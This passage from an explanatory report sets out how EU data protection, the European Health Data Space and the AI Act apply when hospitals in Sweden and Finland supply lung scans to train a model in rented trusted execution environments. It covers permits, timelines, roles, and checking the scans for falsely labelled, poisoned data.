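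For most rented TEEs, it seems safer to treat the scans as personal data and the provider as a processor, because providers often manage the attestation service and sometimes the keys. If the hospitals control both, the provider has a much better argument that the scans are not personal data in its hands. This matters less to the hospitals than they might expect, because the scans are personal data in their own hands either way. A company also cannot rely on EDPS v SRB to avoid responsibility under the EHDS, which treats it as a controller of the pseudonymised records even though the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key.

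Some of this could still change. The EDPB's guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also negotiating a wider reform of its digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed in October to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, with an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

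### Three hospitals in two countries

Suppose two hospitals in Sweden and one in Finland contribute scans to a lung model in a shared TEE, and a Swedish software company will sell the trained model. The company applies for the data under the EHDS in April 2029.

The company can submit one application in Sweden, which the system forwards to Finland. Each country's access body decides on its own data, although one may recognise the other's permit. The company has to explain why anonymised scans would not be enough, who will have access, what computing resources it needs and which of its own datasets it will bring. It could ask for confidential GPUs at this stage.

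The access bodies have three months to decide, the hospitals then have three months to deliver the data, and the access bodies have two more months to prepare it. Training could therefore start in December 2029. If the access bodies use the extensions available for decisions and deliveries, the start could be delayed to June 2030 or later.

The company can process the scans in a rented TEE only if the TEE is part of a secure processing environment that meets Article 73. For data from two countries, the national contact points can ask the Commission to provide a shared environment. The contact points are then joint controllers for the processing there, and the Commission is their processor.

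The hospitals could instead cooperate under their own agreement, as they can today. They could then choose the TEE themselves, but they would need their own legal basis under the GDPR and would need to agree on who is responsible for what. EDPB guidelines on scientific research address how to divide responsibilities between several organisations, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

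The table shows what the technology can contribute to each duty under the EHDS route.

| Duty | What the technology can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Have a lawful purpose and a permit | Very little | Apply, justify the use and decide |
| Keep outsiders from reading scans | Isolate the data and release keys only after attestation | Choose the provider, install patches and guard the building |
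| Admit only the people named in the permit | Refuse other accounts | Check identities and notice borrowed logins |
| Respect opt-outs | Filter out listed patients | Inform patients and keep the list correct |
| Let out only non-personal data | Send every file through an output check | Decide whether the trained model is anonymous |
| Keep evidence for audits | Sign records of which code used which data | Read the records and act on them |
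| Guard against poisoning | Detect later changes and run agreed checks | Label scans honestly, choose the checks and investigate suspicious results |
| Answer to patients and regulators | Supply proof of what ran | Sign contracts, handle complaints and pay fines |

The company's poisoning duty under the AI Act starts on 2 August 2028, about 16 months before the company could receive the scans, so it will apply to this model. Signed records cannot reveal false labels, so someone has to look at the scans. If 250 of one hospital's 10,000 scans had false labels, an independent radiologist who re-read 200 at random would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. With 50 false labels, the chance would be about 64%. Radiologists also make honest mistakes, so one wrong label would justify checking more scans but would not prove an attack.

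The other hospitals and the company may have no right to run such a check. The access body could arrange it while preparing the data, because the law allows it to handle scans from every hospital in its country. Article 73 does not require the body to do this, so the company should ask for the check in its application.
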